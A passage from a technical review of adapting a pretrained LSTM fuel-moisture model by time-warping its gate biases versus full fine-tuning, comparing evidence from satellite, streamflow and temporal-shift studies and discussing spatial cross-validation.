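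Hirschi traces this to the sensors that supplied the source data, whose readings seem to stop rising at about 27%. In May 2024, the sensor at a station southwest of Denver stayed below 28% through a week of repeated rain. After a storm at Slapout in spring 1996, the 10-hour dowels reached nearly 50%. When given the Slapout weather, the source network peaked at about 27%, like the sensors.

Retraining thousands of weights corrects this fault, but changing the network's speed doesn't. The network learned from the source data to give about the same answer for damp wood and soaked wood, and two uniform shifts are too inflexible to separate the two. The error fell to 6.06 when Hirschi retrained only the dense and output layers, and to 5.39 with only the LSTM layer retrained. Retraining either part of the network could therefore compensate for the ceiling, much as retraining one block repaired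 noise in another in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

This is an example of the risk that supporters of full fine-tuning point to. The theory behind time-warping covers a difference in drying speed, but the source and target data also differed in how people measured moisture.

The RMSE overstates the practical harm. In almost all of the 13 standard fuel types that wildfire researchers use, fire stops spreading once moisture rises to a threshold that is below 25%. A fire manager needs to know whether twigs are too wet to burn, but usually not whether their moisture is 35% or 60%. However, the 30% cut-off depends on the measured moisture, which a forecaster doesn't have in advance, and it removes the cases in which time-warping fails. The error of 3.35 therefore applies only to times when the twigs turned out to be fairly dry.

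### Where the change lies

If the fuel classes differ mainly in how quickly their moisture changes, retraining the LSTM layer should work better than retraining the layers after it. The results for the drier twigs fit this expectation well. Retraining the LSTM layer gave the lowest error of any method, 3.30, while freezing it gave the highest of the six, 4.69, almost the same as the 4.73 from a linear regression with no memory. The dense layers process one hour at a time, so they probably could not restore the quick changes that an LSTM trained on 10-hour fuel had smoothed out.

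The results for larger wood do not show this pattern. The two kinds of freezing gave errors of 2.15 and 2.25 for 100-hour fuel, and both gave 2.33 for 1,000-hour fuel. Some of the 64 LSTM units may already have had long memories, and retraining the dense layers could give those units more weight without changing the LSTM. Retraining the LSTM layer also adjusts seven times as many parameters as retraining the other layers, so even the result for twigs does not isolate the effect of which layer is retrained.

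Hirschi expected the combined method to do best, because it uses pretraining, theory and all the target data. It had the lowest error for 1,000-hour fuel and, by a negligible margin, for the full set of twig readings. But it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning for 100-hour fuel and for the drier twigs, where it also did worse than time-warping alone. So shifting the biases first didn't reliably give fine-tuning a better starting point.

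### The unadapted network and the Nelson model

Before adapting the network, Hirschi used it to predict the moisture of the 10-hour dowels over the whole Slapout study. The data in this zero-shot test differed from the training data in several ways. The network had been trained on sensor readings and weather forecasts from 2023 and 2024. In the test, it received station weather from 1996 and 1997, and its predictions were compared with measurements from weighed dowels. Slapout, at 36.6° north, is also just south of the training region, which ends at 37°.

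The RMSE was 3.21 on the 1,134 readings up to 30% moisture. It rose to 6.79 on all 1,232 readings, again largely because of the sensor ceiling. Hirschi regards 3.21 as consistent with the source network's earlier error, which the thesis gives as 3.02 ± 1.12. That range is misleadingly wide because *A Recurrent Neural Network for Forecasting Dead Fuel Moisture Content* calculates it as the square root of the standard deviation of the squared error. The ordinary standard deviation of the RMSE would be only about 0.2. The zero-shot result still agrees with the source error by this stricter standard, so the network seems to have transferred to a new place and time for fairly dry 10-hour fuel.

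As another comparison, the table includes Carlson and colleagues' figures for the Nelson model, the physics-based standard, in the version that uses hourly weather. They reported its R² at Slapout but not its RMSE.

| Readings | Nelson, whole study | Unadapted network, whole study | Time-warping, test period | Full fine-tuning, test period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-hour, all | 0.79 | 0.56 | – | – |
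| 10-hour, up to 30% | 0.61 | 0.65 | – | – |
| 1-hour, all | 0.64 | – | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| 1-hour, up to 30% | 0.46 | – | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 100-hour | 0.75 | – | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 1,000-hour | 0.56 | – | 0.54 | 0.59 |

Only the 10-hour rows compare the models over the same period. In those rows the Nelson model had an advantage, because researchers had calibrated it on the Slapout readings and the network's training data included none of them. The network's slightly higher R² on the drier readings is therefore a good result. But the Nelson model did better with weather data every 15 minutes, so the hourly figures are not its best.

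For the other sizes, the adapted networks were tested only on the last months of 1997, while the Nelson figures cover the entire study. R² depends on how much moisture varied in each period, so we can't tell from these rows which model is better. They do suggest that time-warping's accuracy is in the same range as the Nelson model's for larger wood.

### The shifts that the search chose

The grid search also tested the theory. If a trained network behaved like the hand-built unit, the best shifts would be close to the values from the formulas. The table compares these ideal shifts with the means Hirschi reports, followed by the standard deviation and range over 100 runs.

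| Fuel | Ideal forget shift | Fitted forget shift | Ideal input shift | Fitted input shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-hour | −2.79 | −1.31 ± 0.50 (−3.33 to −0.42) | +2.79 | +1.82 ± 2.19 (−1.67 to 5.00) |
| 100-hour | +2.35 | +1.89 ± 0.61 (0.42 to 3.33) | −2.35 | −1.01 ± 2.06 (−4.17 to 4.17) |
| 1,000-hour | +4.66 | +1.15 ± 1.46 (−4.17 to 3.75) | −4.66 | −1.62 ± 3.81 (−5.00 to 5.00) |

The forget-bias shifts for 1-hour and 100-hour fuel support the theory's prediction about direction. In all 100 runs, the search lowered the bias for 1-hour fuel and raised it for 100-hour fuel, although the procedure did not require either direction. The other shifts had the expected sign on average but not in every run.

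The sizes of the shifts match the theory less well. In a hand-built unit with a 10-hour lag, the average fitted forget shifts would produce lags of about 3 hours for twigs, 63 hours for 100-hour fuel and 31 hours for 1,000-hour fuel. A real network may convert shifts into lags differently. Still, under the theory, 1,000-hour fuel needs a much larger forget shift than 100-hour fuel, but its average fitted shift was smaller.

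The predictions for 100-hour and 1,000-hour fuel are also hard to tell apart. Hirschi correlated each network's predictions with its own predictions some hours earlier. For twigs, this correlation was no longer statistically significant after about 7 hours and then followed a daily cycle. For 100-hour and 1,000-hour fuel, it declined slowly and almost identically. Time-warping evidently made the network respond faster for twigs and more slowly for larger wood, but it didn't clearly distinguish 100-hour from 1,000-hour fuel. The adaptation data may contain too little information to do so, since the training and validation periods together cover only about 12 time lags of a 1,000-hour log.

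The input shifts varied so much that their averages mean little. For 1,000-hour fuel, the median was −4.17 and the mean −1.62. Some runs landed at each end of the grid, ±5, so their best values may lie outside it. For twigs, the shifts may vary partly because a gate cannot open beyond 1, so different shifts can have similar effects. At the average learned bias of 0.11, and ignoring the weights, a shift of +1.82 opens the input gate to 0.87 and a shift of +5 opens it to 0.99.

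Hirschi plans to predict unmeasured fuels from their time lag alone, but the fitted shifts don't yet follow a pattern that would allow it.

### Are the learned biases stable?

The consistency of the gate biases between runs is weak evidence of a learned structure if they started at the Keras defaults of 1 and 0, because their averages ended close to those values, at 1.14 and 0.11. They very probably did start there, since according to the paper on the source network, every setting missing from its list stayed at the default of TensorFlow, the software library that Keras runs on.

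Training did change the biases of individual units. After training, the standard deviation of the biases within a network averaged 0.23 for the forget gate and 0.39 for the input gate. Hirschi also formally tested whether all 100 networks had the same distribution of biases, and rejected that hypothesis for both gates.

Showing that training converges on particular biases would require starting the networks from clearly different values and checking whether they reach the same biases. The forget shifts for 1-hour and 100-hour fuel are better evidence for the method. Within each fuel class, the shift has the same sign in all 100 networks, which shows that the networks respond alike to the change that time-warping makes.

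### What the spreads leave out

The ± figures for the adapted networks show how much results vary between repeated training runs. Every run used the same few hundred test readings, so the figures don't measure how the errors would change in another autumn.

The standard deviations also describe the spread among single networks, not the uncertainty in an average over 100 of them. For the drier twigs, time-warping and full fine-tuning differ by 0.24 points, which is less than either standard deviation. But an average of 100 runs is ten times as precise as a single run, so the gap is about six standard errors. Retraining more networks is unlikely to reverse it, though different weather could.

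The test sample leaves the most uncertainty for large wood, because successive readings repeat much of the same information. The test lasted 3,347 hours, which is about 33 time lags for 100-hour fuel but little more than three for 1,000-hour fuel. If prediction errors persist about as long as moisture does, the 209 readings of 1,000-hour logs provide only as much information as a handful of independent readings. The ranking of methods for that class therefore deserves very little weight. Full fine-tuning's lead on 100-hour fuel is larger and is based on more independent information, but it still comes from one season.

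### What Hirschi tested and what remains a conjecture

Hirschi and colleagues tested the adapted networks only at Slapout, in the months after the adaptation data ended, so they only hypothesize that time-warping performs better at new locations and times.

The Slapout experiment was a limited test of the part of the hypothesis about new times, and the results don't favour it. Full fine-tuning had lower error than time-warping in three of the four comparisons; the exception was the drier twigs. The test period immediately followed the adaptation data, so time-warping could still do better over several years.

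The strongest evidence about new places is indirect. The unadapted network predicted fairly dry 10-hour fuel at Slapout about as well as it had in the Rocky Mountains, so what it learned is worth preserving during adaptation. But little of that seems to depend on the location inputs. When the network's developers retrained it without latitude, longitude and elevation, its error at withheld stations rose by only 1.3%, compared with 78% when they left out the weather inputs.

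This doesn't make it safe to fine-tune the location weights at one site, because a distorted weight can do more harm than a missing input. But it does suggest an easy alternative, which is to retrain the source network without the three location inputs and then fine-tune all its weights. That would remove one of the main reasons to expect full fine-tuning to fail elsewhere. Hirschi already considers dropping latitude and longitude for a different reason, to let the network use field studies from Hawaii, Europe, Australia and East Asia. Testing this network alongside the others at several sites could show whether any advantage time-warping has comes from fitting two numbers or only from leaving the location weights alone.

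## What happens in regions and periods the model was not adapted to

Hirschi had twig and log measurements from only one site. Researchers who work with satellite images and rivers have data from hundreds of places, so they can adapt a network to some places and test it on others. The studies below show whether a network that changes less during adaptation tends to predict better in places it wasn't adapted to. However, none of them used time-warping, and few of their restrictions on adaptation come from a theory of what differs between places.

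### Satellite images from countries left out of the adaptation data

*Fine-tune Smarter, Not Harder* (Marti Escofet, Blumenstiel and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to adapt geospatial foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on unlabelled satellite images. The three main models were Clay v1 (92 million parameters), Prithvi 1.0 (86 million) and Prithvi 2.0 (304 million). Prithvi 1.0 was pretrained only on images of the United States, and Prithvi 2.0 on images from around the world. All three are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches, represent each patch as a list of numbers and revise these lists layer by layer. A simple output layer then assigns a class to every pixel.

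| Method | What training adjusts | Trained values in Prithvi 2.0, besides the output layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | The output layer only | 0 |
| Prompt tuning | 100 extra lists of numbers fed into every layer | 2.5 million (0.8%) |
| LoRA, rank 16 | Low-rank updates to several weight matrices in every layer | 5.5 million (1.8%) |
| ViT Adapter | A small second network that exchanges information with the first | 20 million (6.6%) |
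| Full fine-tuning | Everything | 304 million |

The experiment tests restricted fine-tuning in general, not the effect of changing a few parameters chosen by theory. Prompts and adapters leave the pretrained weights unchanged and alter the signals that pass through them. None of the methods, including LoRA, is based on a theory of how landscapes differ between countries.

The five datasets covered floods on six continents, burn scars in the United States, land cover in Europe, cashew plantations in Benin and crop types in South Africa. The score is mean intersection over union. For each class, this is the number of pixels that both the prediction and the correct map assign to the class, divided by the number that either assigns to it, and the score is the average over the classes. A perfect prediction scores 100%.

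In regions that also supplied training images, LoRA and full fine-tuning scored within 1.5 points of each other on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, cashew plantations, full fine-tuning led by 3 points with Prithvi 2.0, 10 with Clay and 24 with Prithvi 1.0. That test set has only 50 images from two locations, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain, though the direction was the same for all three models.

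Two datasets also had images from a region not used in training. The flood data had 15 from Bolivia, and the land-cover data had 807 from Austria and Ireland. The table gives the average score over five training runs.

| Model | Method | Floods, familiar regions | Floods, Bolivia | Land cover, familiar regions | Land cover, Austria and Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clay | Linear probing | 89.6 | 84.9 | 32.7 | 24.4 |
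| Clay | Prompt tuning | 89.7 | 87.3 | 36.9 | 28.8 |
| Clay | LoRA | 90.4 | 88.9 | 38.7 | 28.4 |
| Clay | Full fine-tuning | 90.4 | 88.3 | 38.7 | 29.1 |
| Prithvi 1.0 | Linear probing | 88.8 | 79.6 | 27.1 | 24.0 |
| Prithvi 1.0 | Prompt tuning | 89.0 | 64.4 | 30.0 | 22.7 |
| Prithvi 1.0 | LoRA | 89.3 | 61.3 | 30.6 | 24.1 |
| Prithvi 1.0 | ViT Adapter | 87.7 | 82.3 | 32.9 | 25.7 |
| Prithvi 1.0 | Full fine-tuning | 89.0 | 74.2 | 31.8 | 24.5 |
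| Prithvi 2.0 | Linear probing | 88.1 | 83.2 | 31.3 | 24.9 |
| Prithvi 2.0 | Prompt tuning | 89.3 | 86.2 | 38.4 | 29.8 |
| Prithvi 2.0 | LoRA | 90.0 | 87.6 | 38.8 | 30.2 |
| Prithvi 2.0 | ViT Adapter | 88.5 | 84.9 | 35.1 | 27.0 |
| Prithvi 2.0 | Full fine-tuning | 90.1 | 82.1 | 37.4 | 28.1 |

The best support for training only a few parameters comes from Prithvi 2.0. LoRA and full fine-tuning were practically equal on floods in familiar regions, but LoRA was 5.5 points better in Bolivia. With Clay, the choice hardly mattered. With Prithvi 1.0, LoRA fell to 61.3% in Bolivia, 13 points below full fine-tuning. Across the three models and two held-out regions, each method did better in three of the six comparisons.

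The restricted methods also differed from one another more than they differed from full fine-tuning. With Prithvi 1.0 in Bolivia, their scores ranged from 61.3% to 82.3%, and the number of trained values doesn't explain the order. Training only the output layer involves the fewest values and did well. LoRA trains about 2 million more and did worst, and the adapter trains 12 million more and did best.

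Linear probing scored 79.6% in Bolivia with the same pretrained features that LoRA used, so those features were good enough for finding water there, even though they were learned only from American images. The supplement to *Fine-tune Smarter, Not Harder* suggests that LoRA failed there because of instability. Between training runs, the standard deviation of the Bolivian scores was 4.6 points with LoRA and 9.0 with prompt tuning, compared with 0.1 in familiar regions. Testing these models only on images from familiar regions would not have revealed the problem.

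Fifteen images of one flood are weak evidence for ranking methods, and repeated training runs can't show how the ranking would change with another flood. The learning rate may matter too. Marti Escofet and colleagues chose it separately for each combination of model, dataset and method, using 16 trials. Wortsman and colleagues found that a rate can look safe on familiar images and still do badly on shifted ones, so an unlucky choice could explain some of the larger gaps in Bolivia.

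Pretraining didn't guarantee an advantage in new regions either. A UNet trained from random weights on the flood images scored 87.8% in Bolivia, slightly above the best Prithvi result. The comparison isn't quite fair because the UNet had a more powerful output stage than the other networks, but there may be little pretrained knowledge worth protecting on an easy task such as finding water. On land cover, which is harder, the UNet scored 25.4% in Austria and Ireland, compared with 30.2% for Prithvi 2.0 with LoRA.

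The supplement also measures how unfamiliar the held-out images were, using the distance between each image's features and those of the nearest training image. In Prithvi 2.0 before adaptation, this distance was 1.6 times as large for the Bolivian images as for ordinary test images, and 1.1 times as large for the Austrian and Irish ones. LoRA's lead over full fine-tuning was 5.5 points in Bolivia and 2.1 in Austria and Ireland. This fits the idea that changing fewer parameters helps more when images are less like the adaptation data. But the evidence comes from one model and two regions, and a point on a two-class flood map is not equivalent to a point on a 19-class land-cover map.

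Full fine-tuning roughly halved these distances on the flood data and broke up the model's clusters of images from the same region. Marti Escofet and colleagues interpret this as forgetting. The smaller distances alone are poor evidence of forgetting, since training may have shrunk the scale of all the features. After full fine-tuning, the Bolivian images were still 1.4 times as far away as ordinary test images.

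Marti Escofet and colleagues expect restricted methods to struggle with more extreme changes, such as moving from ordinary images to radar, because the model may need new features that small updates might not be able to supply.

### Rivers without a gauge

The closest match to the fuel moisture question comes from hydrology. Many rivers have no gauge to measure their flow, so forecasters need models that work without flow data from those rivers. They usually train one LSTM on hundreds of catchments, the areas of land that drain to each gauge. It predicts daily flow from the weather and fixed properties of the catchment, such as slope and forest cover.

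Shokri, Bennett and Robertson (2026), in *Regional fine-tuning of LSTMs for improved streamflow predictions in ungauged catchments*, tested locally fine-tuned LSTMs on catchments treated as ungauged. They divided 218 Australian catchments into four groups and trained the base LSTM on three. For each catchment in the fourth group, they fine-tuned a separate copy on about nine of the nearest gauged catchments, then tested it on the target catchment, whose flow records were not used in training. They repeated this for each group and used ten random starts.

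They fine-tuned every parameter in one version, and in the other they froze the LSTM and trained only the output layer. The network has 256 LSTM units and 14 inputs, which gives about 4 × 256 × (14 + 256 + 1) = 277,504 parameters in the LSTM and 257 in the output layer, so the second version trained less than 0.1% of the parameters.

The fine-tuning gave nearby catchments more weight, in proportion to one over the squared distance. The adaptation data were therefore less varied than the count of nine catchments implies. If the nine were 10, 20 and so on up to 90 kilometres away, the nearest would get 65% of the total weight. Together they would provide as much variety as 2.2 equally weighted catchments, by the standard measure of one over the sum of the squared weights.

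The score was the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which has the same formula as R². Fine-tuning improved on the base LSTM in more than 66% of catchments. Fine-tuning only the output layer led to improvement in more catchments than fine-tuning the whole network. The table shows how often each beat the other by a given margin.

| Margin in NSE | Output layer better | Full fine-tuning better |
|---|---|---|
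| More than 0.01 | 39.4% | 48.2% |
| More than 0.05 | 26.1% | 20.2% |
| More than 0.10 | 17.0% | 9.2% |

Full fine-tuning did better than tuning only the output layer in more catchments, but mostly by a small margin. It was ahead by 0.01 to 0.05 in 28% of catchments, while output-layer tuning was ahead by that much in 13%. Where the two differed by more than 0.10, output-layer tuning was ahead in 37 catchments and full fine-tuning in 20. Full fine-tuning also produced more large improvements over the base model and more large losses.

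The two versions differed most in catchments that the LSTM already predicted poorly. Shokri and colleagues suspect that full fine-tuning overfits the few donor catchments. They recommend fine-tuning only the output layer because most users of an ungauged forecast would prefer consistent results. This is sensible when nobody can check where fine-tuning has made predictions worse. A forecaster with a short flow record from the target catchment could instead try both versions and keep the better one.

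In the worst-predicted tenth of catchments, the fine-tuned networks scored slightly below the base LSTM, and an older model with a fixed physical structure did better than any of the LSTMs. Adapting to neighbouring catchments apparently helps little where the river behaves differently from theirs.

Here the restricted network was safer, even though its restriction was a fixed rule not based on hydrological theory. The output layer can only recombine what the LSTM has already learned to track. It can't change how long the model retains information about rain, which time-warping does change.

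### Later years at gauged rivers

Hydrologists have run more comparisons at rivers with gauges, adapting a model to one period and testing it on another. In the first transfer of a streamflow LSTM between continents, researchers trained the network on 671 catchments in the United States, then fine-tuned it for China, Chile and Great Britain. They retrained only the layers before and after the LSTM in one version and the whole network in another. They tested both versions on later years at the catchments used for fine-tuning.

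The restricted version did better in Chile, with 49 catchments. Its average NSE was 0.705 after one year of local data, compared with 0.636 for full retraining, and 0.845 compared with 0.801 after five years. In Great Britain, with 664 catchments, the two were within 0.01 of each other. But in China, with only five catchments, full retraining was slightly better after one year (0.603 against 0.597) and clearly better after four (0.734 against 0.706), so restricting the change because there were few sites would have been a mistake there. Water takes longer to travel through the Chinese catchments because they are larger than the American ones, and the frozen LSTM's memory may not have suited this longer delay.

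Jahangir, Quilty and colleagues (2025), in *A novel hybrid fine-tuning method for supercharging deep learning model development*, kept the LSTM frozen and replaced its output layer with a more flexible random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. In one experiment, they trained an LSTM on 50 catchments and then fitted a separate forest to each of 371 others in the United States and 274 in Germany. They tested on later years, 2007 to 2012 in the United States and 2001 to 2020 in Germany.

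Fine-tuning raised the regional LSTM's median NSE by 13% outside its training sample. It also had a 9% higher median NSE than training a new network for each catchment, and it needed much less computing. A frozen LSTM can evidently supply good features for a later period at a new river. However, a random forest predicts by averaging flows from its training record, so it can't predict a flood larger than any in that record. This is a serious limit for forecasting where weather will become more extreme.

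The method also isn't meant for ungauged rivers. It needs flow records to fit each forest, and Jahangir and colleagues gave the LSTM each catchment's average flow as an input.

Two studies of rivers in southern Québec show how much the source of the adaptation data matters. In *Applying transfer learning techniques to enhance the accuracy of streamflow prediction*, Khoshkalam, Rousseau and colleagues (2023) adapted an American LSTM that also received recent river flows as input. They scored it with the Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE), which combines errors in timing, variability and average flow into one number with a maximum of 1. Without adaptation, its median KGE was 0.837. The best adapted version, which used the most local watersheds, reached 0.942.

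In *Does grouping watersheds by hydrographic regions offer any advantages*, Khoshkalam, Rousseau and colleagues (2025) tested transfer from 671 American watersheds to 31 in Québec. The median KGE was 0.93 for known rivers in a different period, 0.85 for randomly chosen ungauged rivers, and 0.56 when a whole region was ungauged. The models for known rivers used recent flow measurements, which ungauged rivers lack, so part of the first drop comes from losing that input. The second drop, of 0.29, is more informative because both spatial tests used the same kind of model, an LSTM combined with a physical model. It is larger than any average difference between restricted and full retraining in the river studies above.

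### A river model with physics built in

Besides restricting which weights can change, one can apply theory by building it into the model and letting a network learn the remaining quantities. Feng, Beck and colleagues (2023), in *The suitability of differentiable, physics-informed machine learning hydrologic models for ungauged regions*, did this with HBV, a simple model that treats a catchment as a set of connected stores of snow, soil water and groundwater. HBV's equations determine how water moves between the stores, and its parameters set details such as how much runoff a given soil moisture produces.

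An LSTM estimates HBV's parameters from the catchment's properties and weather. HBV then calculates the flow, and training adjusts the LSTM so that the calculated flow matches the measured flow. The LSTM has many weights, so the hybrid isn't a small model. But the LSTM can influence the flow only through HBV's parameters, and the model can't create or destroy water.

This hybrid is more like time-warping than LoRA is, because theory determines which quantities can differ between places. But Feng and colleagues trained it from scratch rather than adapting a pretrained network. They compared it with an ordinary LSTM that predicts flow directly, testing both on catchments across the United States with two weather datasets, Maurer and Daymet.

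The first test left out a random tenth of the catchments at a time, so each held-out catchment usually had neighbours in the training data. The second divided the country into seven regions and left out one region at a time. Both used the same ten years for training and testing. The table gives the median NSE over 531 catchments for the version of the hybrid in which two HBV parameters can change from day to day.

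| Weather data | Held out | LSTM | Hybrid | Hybrid's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maurer | Scattered catchments | 0.65 | 0.64 | −0.01 |
| Maurer | Whole regions | 0.55 | 0.59 | +0.04 |
| Daymet | Scattered catchments | 0.66 | 0.69 | +0.03 |
| Daymet | Whole regions | 0.55 | 0.62 | +0.07 |

The hybrid's lead over the LSTM grew by 0.04 or 0.05 when the nearest training data was further away. The hybrid was better in all but two regions, both in the dry middle of the country. The difference was much larger for ten-year trends. For high flows, the R² between predicted and observed trends fell from 0.76 to 0.27 for the LSTM when whole regions were missing from the training data, but stayed at about 0.77 for the hybrid models.

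Feng and colleagues also mapped one of the learned parameters across the country. A region looked much the same on the map whether or not the network had trained on it, which helps explain why the hybrid lost so little accuracy. The network apparently has simpler things to learn about a place when the hybrid's physical equations cover the rest.

Built-in physics helped in new regions, but it gave no such advantage in their test on another decade at rivers the models were trained on. They trained both kinds of model on data from 1999 to 2008 and tested them on the same catchments in the preceding decade, 1989 to 1999. The two were about equally good at trends in high flows, with an R² of 0.88 for one version of the hybrid and 0.87 for the LSTM. The LSTM was better at trends in median and low flows.

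The theory also made predictions worse where it was wrong. Feng and colleagues suspect that HBV's simple groundwater store caused the poor low-flow trends. Their results also suggest that the Maurer rainfall data have larger errors. An LSTM may learn to correct these errors, but a model that conserves water has to carry them into its streamflow predictions. Time-warping had a similar problem with the sensor ceiling in its source data.

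### How accuracy falls after the training period

In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of time more broadly, using six tasks based on dated records. They trained models on earlier years and tested them on later ones. For yearbook portraits, they trained on photographs from 1930 to 1970 and tested on the following decades. For satellite images, they trained on data up to 2015 and tested on 2016 and 2017.

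In the table, the first two columns of scores come from a model trained on all the earlier data at once. The last two come from models trained on one period after another, one with ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights and the other with elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered in earlier periods. Scores are accuracy in per cent, except for hospital deaths, where the score is the percentage of pairs in which the model ranks a patient who died as at higher risk than one who survived.

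| Task | All at once, same period | All at once, later | Fine-tuned in sequence, later | Sequence with penalty, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender in yearbook portraits | 98.0 | 79.5 | 82.0 | 80.1 |
| Land use in satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 44.3 | 44.0 |
| Readmission to hospital | 73.0 | 61.3 | 62.2 | 66.4 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 63.4 | 62.1 |
| Topic of news headlines | 79.4 | 70.4 | 69.6 | 69.4 |
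| Subject of preprints from titles | 53.8 | 45.9 | 50.3 | 50.4 |

Scores fell by 4 to 18 points after the training period. On the satellite and hospital tasks, they kept falling as the test data became more recent. On the yearbook portraits, however, the models did better on photographs from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s. The number of years elapsed is therefore an imperfect measure of how much the data have changed.

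Yao and colleagues did not test freezing or LoRA, so their results can't settle whether a smaller update lasts longer. The penalty is the nearest equivalent. It clearly beat ordinary sequential fine-tuning on only one task, hospital readmission, where accuracy varied by several points between runs. It did slightly worse on four tasks and practically the same on preprints. Preserving what a model learned from old data isn't obviously useful when new data are increasingly different, and the penalty can even make the model slower to learn a real trend.

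How the model used its earlier data mattered more. Training on all of that data at once was almost 10 points better than sequential fine-tuning on both satellite images and hospital deaths. On preprint titles, where recent years are more informative about the next ones, sequential fine-tuning was over 4 points better.

### Distance and the number of sites

If restricting which parameters change preserves what a model has learned about other places, the restricted model's advantage should grow as the test moves further from the adaptation data. In the table, a positive number means the restricted model did better. "Close" means familiar regions, or rivers near the training gauges, and "distant" means a region that supplied no data. The first row comes from Kumar and colleagues' satellite experiment.

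| Restricted model, compared with the unrestricted one | Places that supplied data | Distant test | Lead, close | Lead, distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer only, land use | North America | Africa and Europe | −7.4 points | +4.6 points |
| LoRA on Clay, floods | Floods on several continents | Bolivia | 0.0 | +0.6 |
| LoRA on Prithvi 1.0, floods | Same | Bolivia | +0.3 | −12.9 |
| LoRA on Prithvi 2.0, floods | Same | Bolivia | −0.1 | +5.5 |
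| LoRA on Clay, land cover | Several European countries | Austria and Ireland | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| LoRA on Prithvi 1.0, land cover | Same | Austria and Ireland | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| LoRA on Prithvi 2.0, land cover | Same | Austria and Ireland | +1.4 | +2.1 |
| Hybrid river model, Maurer weather | Six of seven US regions | The seventh region | −0.01 NSE | +0.04 NSE |
| Hybrid river model, Daymet weather | Same | The seventh region | +0.03 NSE | +0.07 NSE |

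In seven of the nine rows, the restricted model does better relative to its counterpart in the distant test than in the close one. This gives the idea some support, but the rows are not independent, because they share models and test images, and several of the changes are smaller than the variation between training runs. The one large reversal, Prithvi 1.0 in Bolivia, is also bigger than any of the gains. The hybrid river model provides the most reliable evidence, because its result covers hundreds of catchments and holds with both sets of weather data. Its restriction is also the only one in the table that comes from a theory of the system.

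Tests in later periods give less support to the idea that changing only a few parameters transfers better. Time-warping mostly had higher errors than full fine-tuning in the later months at Slapout, and the hybrid river model had no overall advantage in another decade. At the gauged rivers abroad, the restricted approach did better in Chile but worse in China. A model tested later at the same place still benefits from having learned that place's peculiarities.

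The other prediction, from the linear model, was that restriction helps less as more sites supply adaptation data. None of these experiments tested this directly by comparing restricted and full adaptation while changing only the number of sites. Contrary to the predicted order, full retraining did better than restricted adaptation with five Chinese catchments and did worse with 49 Chilean ones. More years of data did shift the comparison towards full retraining in all three countries, by 0.02 to 0.03 in NSE in Chile and China and by less than 0.01 in Great Britain. This is expected if extra readings reduce overfitting to noise, but it doesn't show how many sites a model needs before full fine-tuning stops overfitting to their peculiarities.

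## What a fair test on new places and times requires

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of Hirschi's adapted networks anywhere but Slapout. An experiment that could settle which method transfers better would start every method from the same pretrained networks, adapt them at some sites in some years, and score them at other sites in later years.

### Splitting by site and period together

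Suppose field crews have measured fuel at 40 sites from 2021 to 2026. The experimenter adapts the networks on readings from 20 of the sites up to the end of 2024, and tests them at the other 20 sites from 2025 onwards. The adaptation data must exclude earlier readings from the test sites, or the places would no longer be new. The experimenter must also exclude readings from 2025 onwards at the adaptation sites, because they reflect the same seasons' weather as the test. These two excluded groups can still serve as extra tests, the first of new places alone and the second of later times alone.

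The same rule applies to every choice, including when to stop training, which learning rate to use and which two shifts to keep. With several adaptation sites, the experimenter can set one aside for making these choices. If a test site is beside one of the Rocky Mountain stations used to pretrain the source network, the network has already been trained on data from that area, even if the adaptation used none. Retraining the source network without the stations near the test sites would solve this.

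### Why random splits flatter flexible models

Cross-validation divides a dataset into parts called folds, then tests a model on each fold after fitting it to the others. If the folds are random and neighbouring readings are correlated, almost every test reading closely resembles one in the training data. A flexible model can then score well by reproducing whatever neighbouring readings have in common, including local quirks. A model with two fitted numbers has much less scope to do this, so a random split can rank the two models wrongly.

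*Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* (Roberts, Bahn and colleagues, 2017) used simulated species to demonstrate the problem. Body mass followed a three-parameter curve with latitude, and closely related species deviated from it in similar ways. The task was to pick the right curve from eight of increasing complexity. Random cross-validation selected the right curve in at most 18% of the simulations and usually selected one that was too complex. A regression that modelled the relatedness directly was right in 60%, and cross-validation that kept related species in the same fold also did well.

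Testing on randomly held-out data can greatly overstate how well a model predicts in new places. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, predicted forest biomass in central Africa from 36 satellite, climate and terrain variables. The R² was 0.53 with random folds and 0.14 when they held out whole geographic clusters. More than 100 km from the nearest training data, the R² was practically zero. A model using only the coordinates did about as well as the full one, and a point's location could be predicted from the 36 variables to within about 25 km. The full model had apparently learned where each point was more than how climate or terrain affects biomass.

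Holding out later periods doesn't remove this problem if the sites stay the same. *A Unified Multisensor Machine-Learning Framework for Live Fuel Moisture Content Retrieval* (2026) estimated the moisture of living plants and compared a split by time with one that held out whole sites. Holding out sites lowered R² by 0.186 for grass, 0.126 for shrubs and 0.095 for trees. Holding out sites may still be too easy a test of transfer to a new region, because the training data can include a neighbouring site with the same climate.

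### The dispute over spatial cross-validation

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, disagree that test sites should be far from training sites. A map's accuracy is an average over all its points, many of which may lie close to a measurement, so a test that uses only distant points measures accuracy where the map is hardest to predict. They recommend choosing new test locations at random from the whole area, with known probabilities. This gives an unbiased estimate of the map's accuracy however strongly neighbouring points are correlated.

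One simulation study compared random cross-validation with two spatial methods on a biomass map of part of the Amazon basin, where the true error could be calculated. Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the training points were spread evenly or at random, but too optimistic when they were clustered. The two spatial methods were too pessimistic in every case. Roberts and colleagues had also warned that spatial methods could be too pessimistic, because holding out a region can remove a whole climate from the training data.

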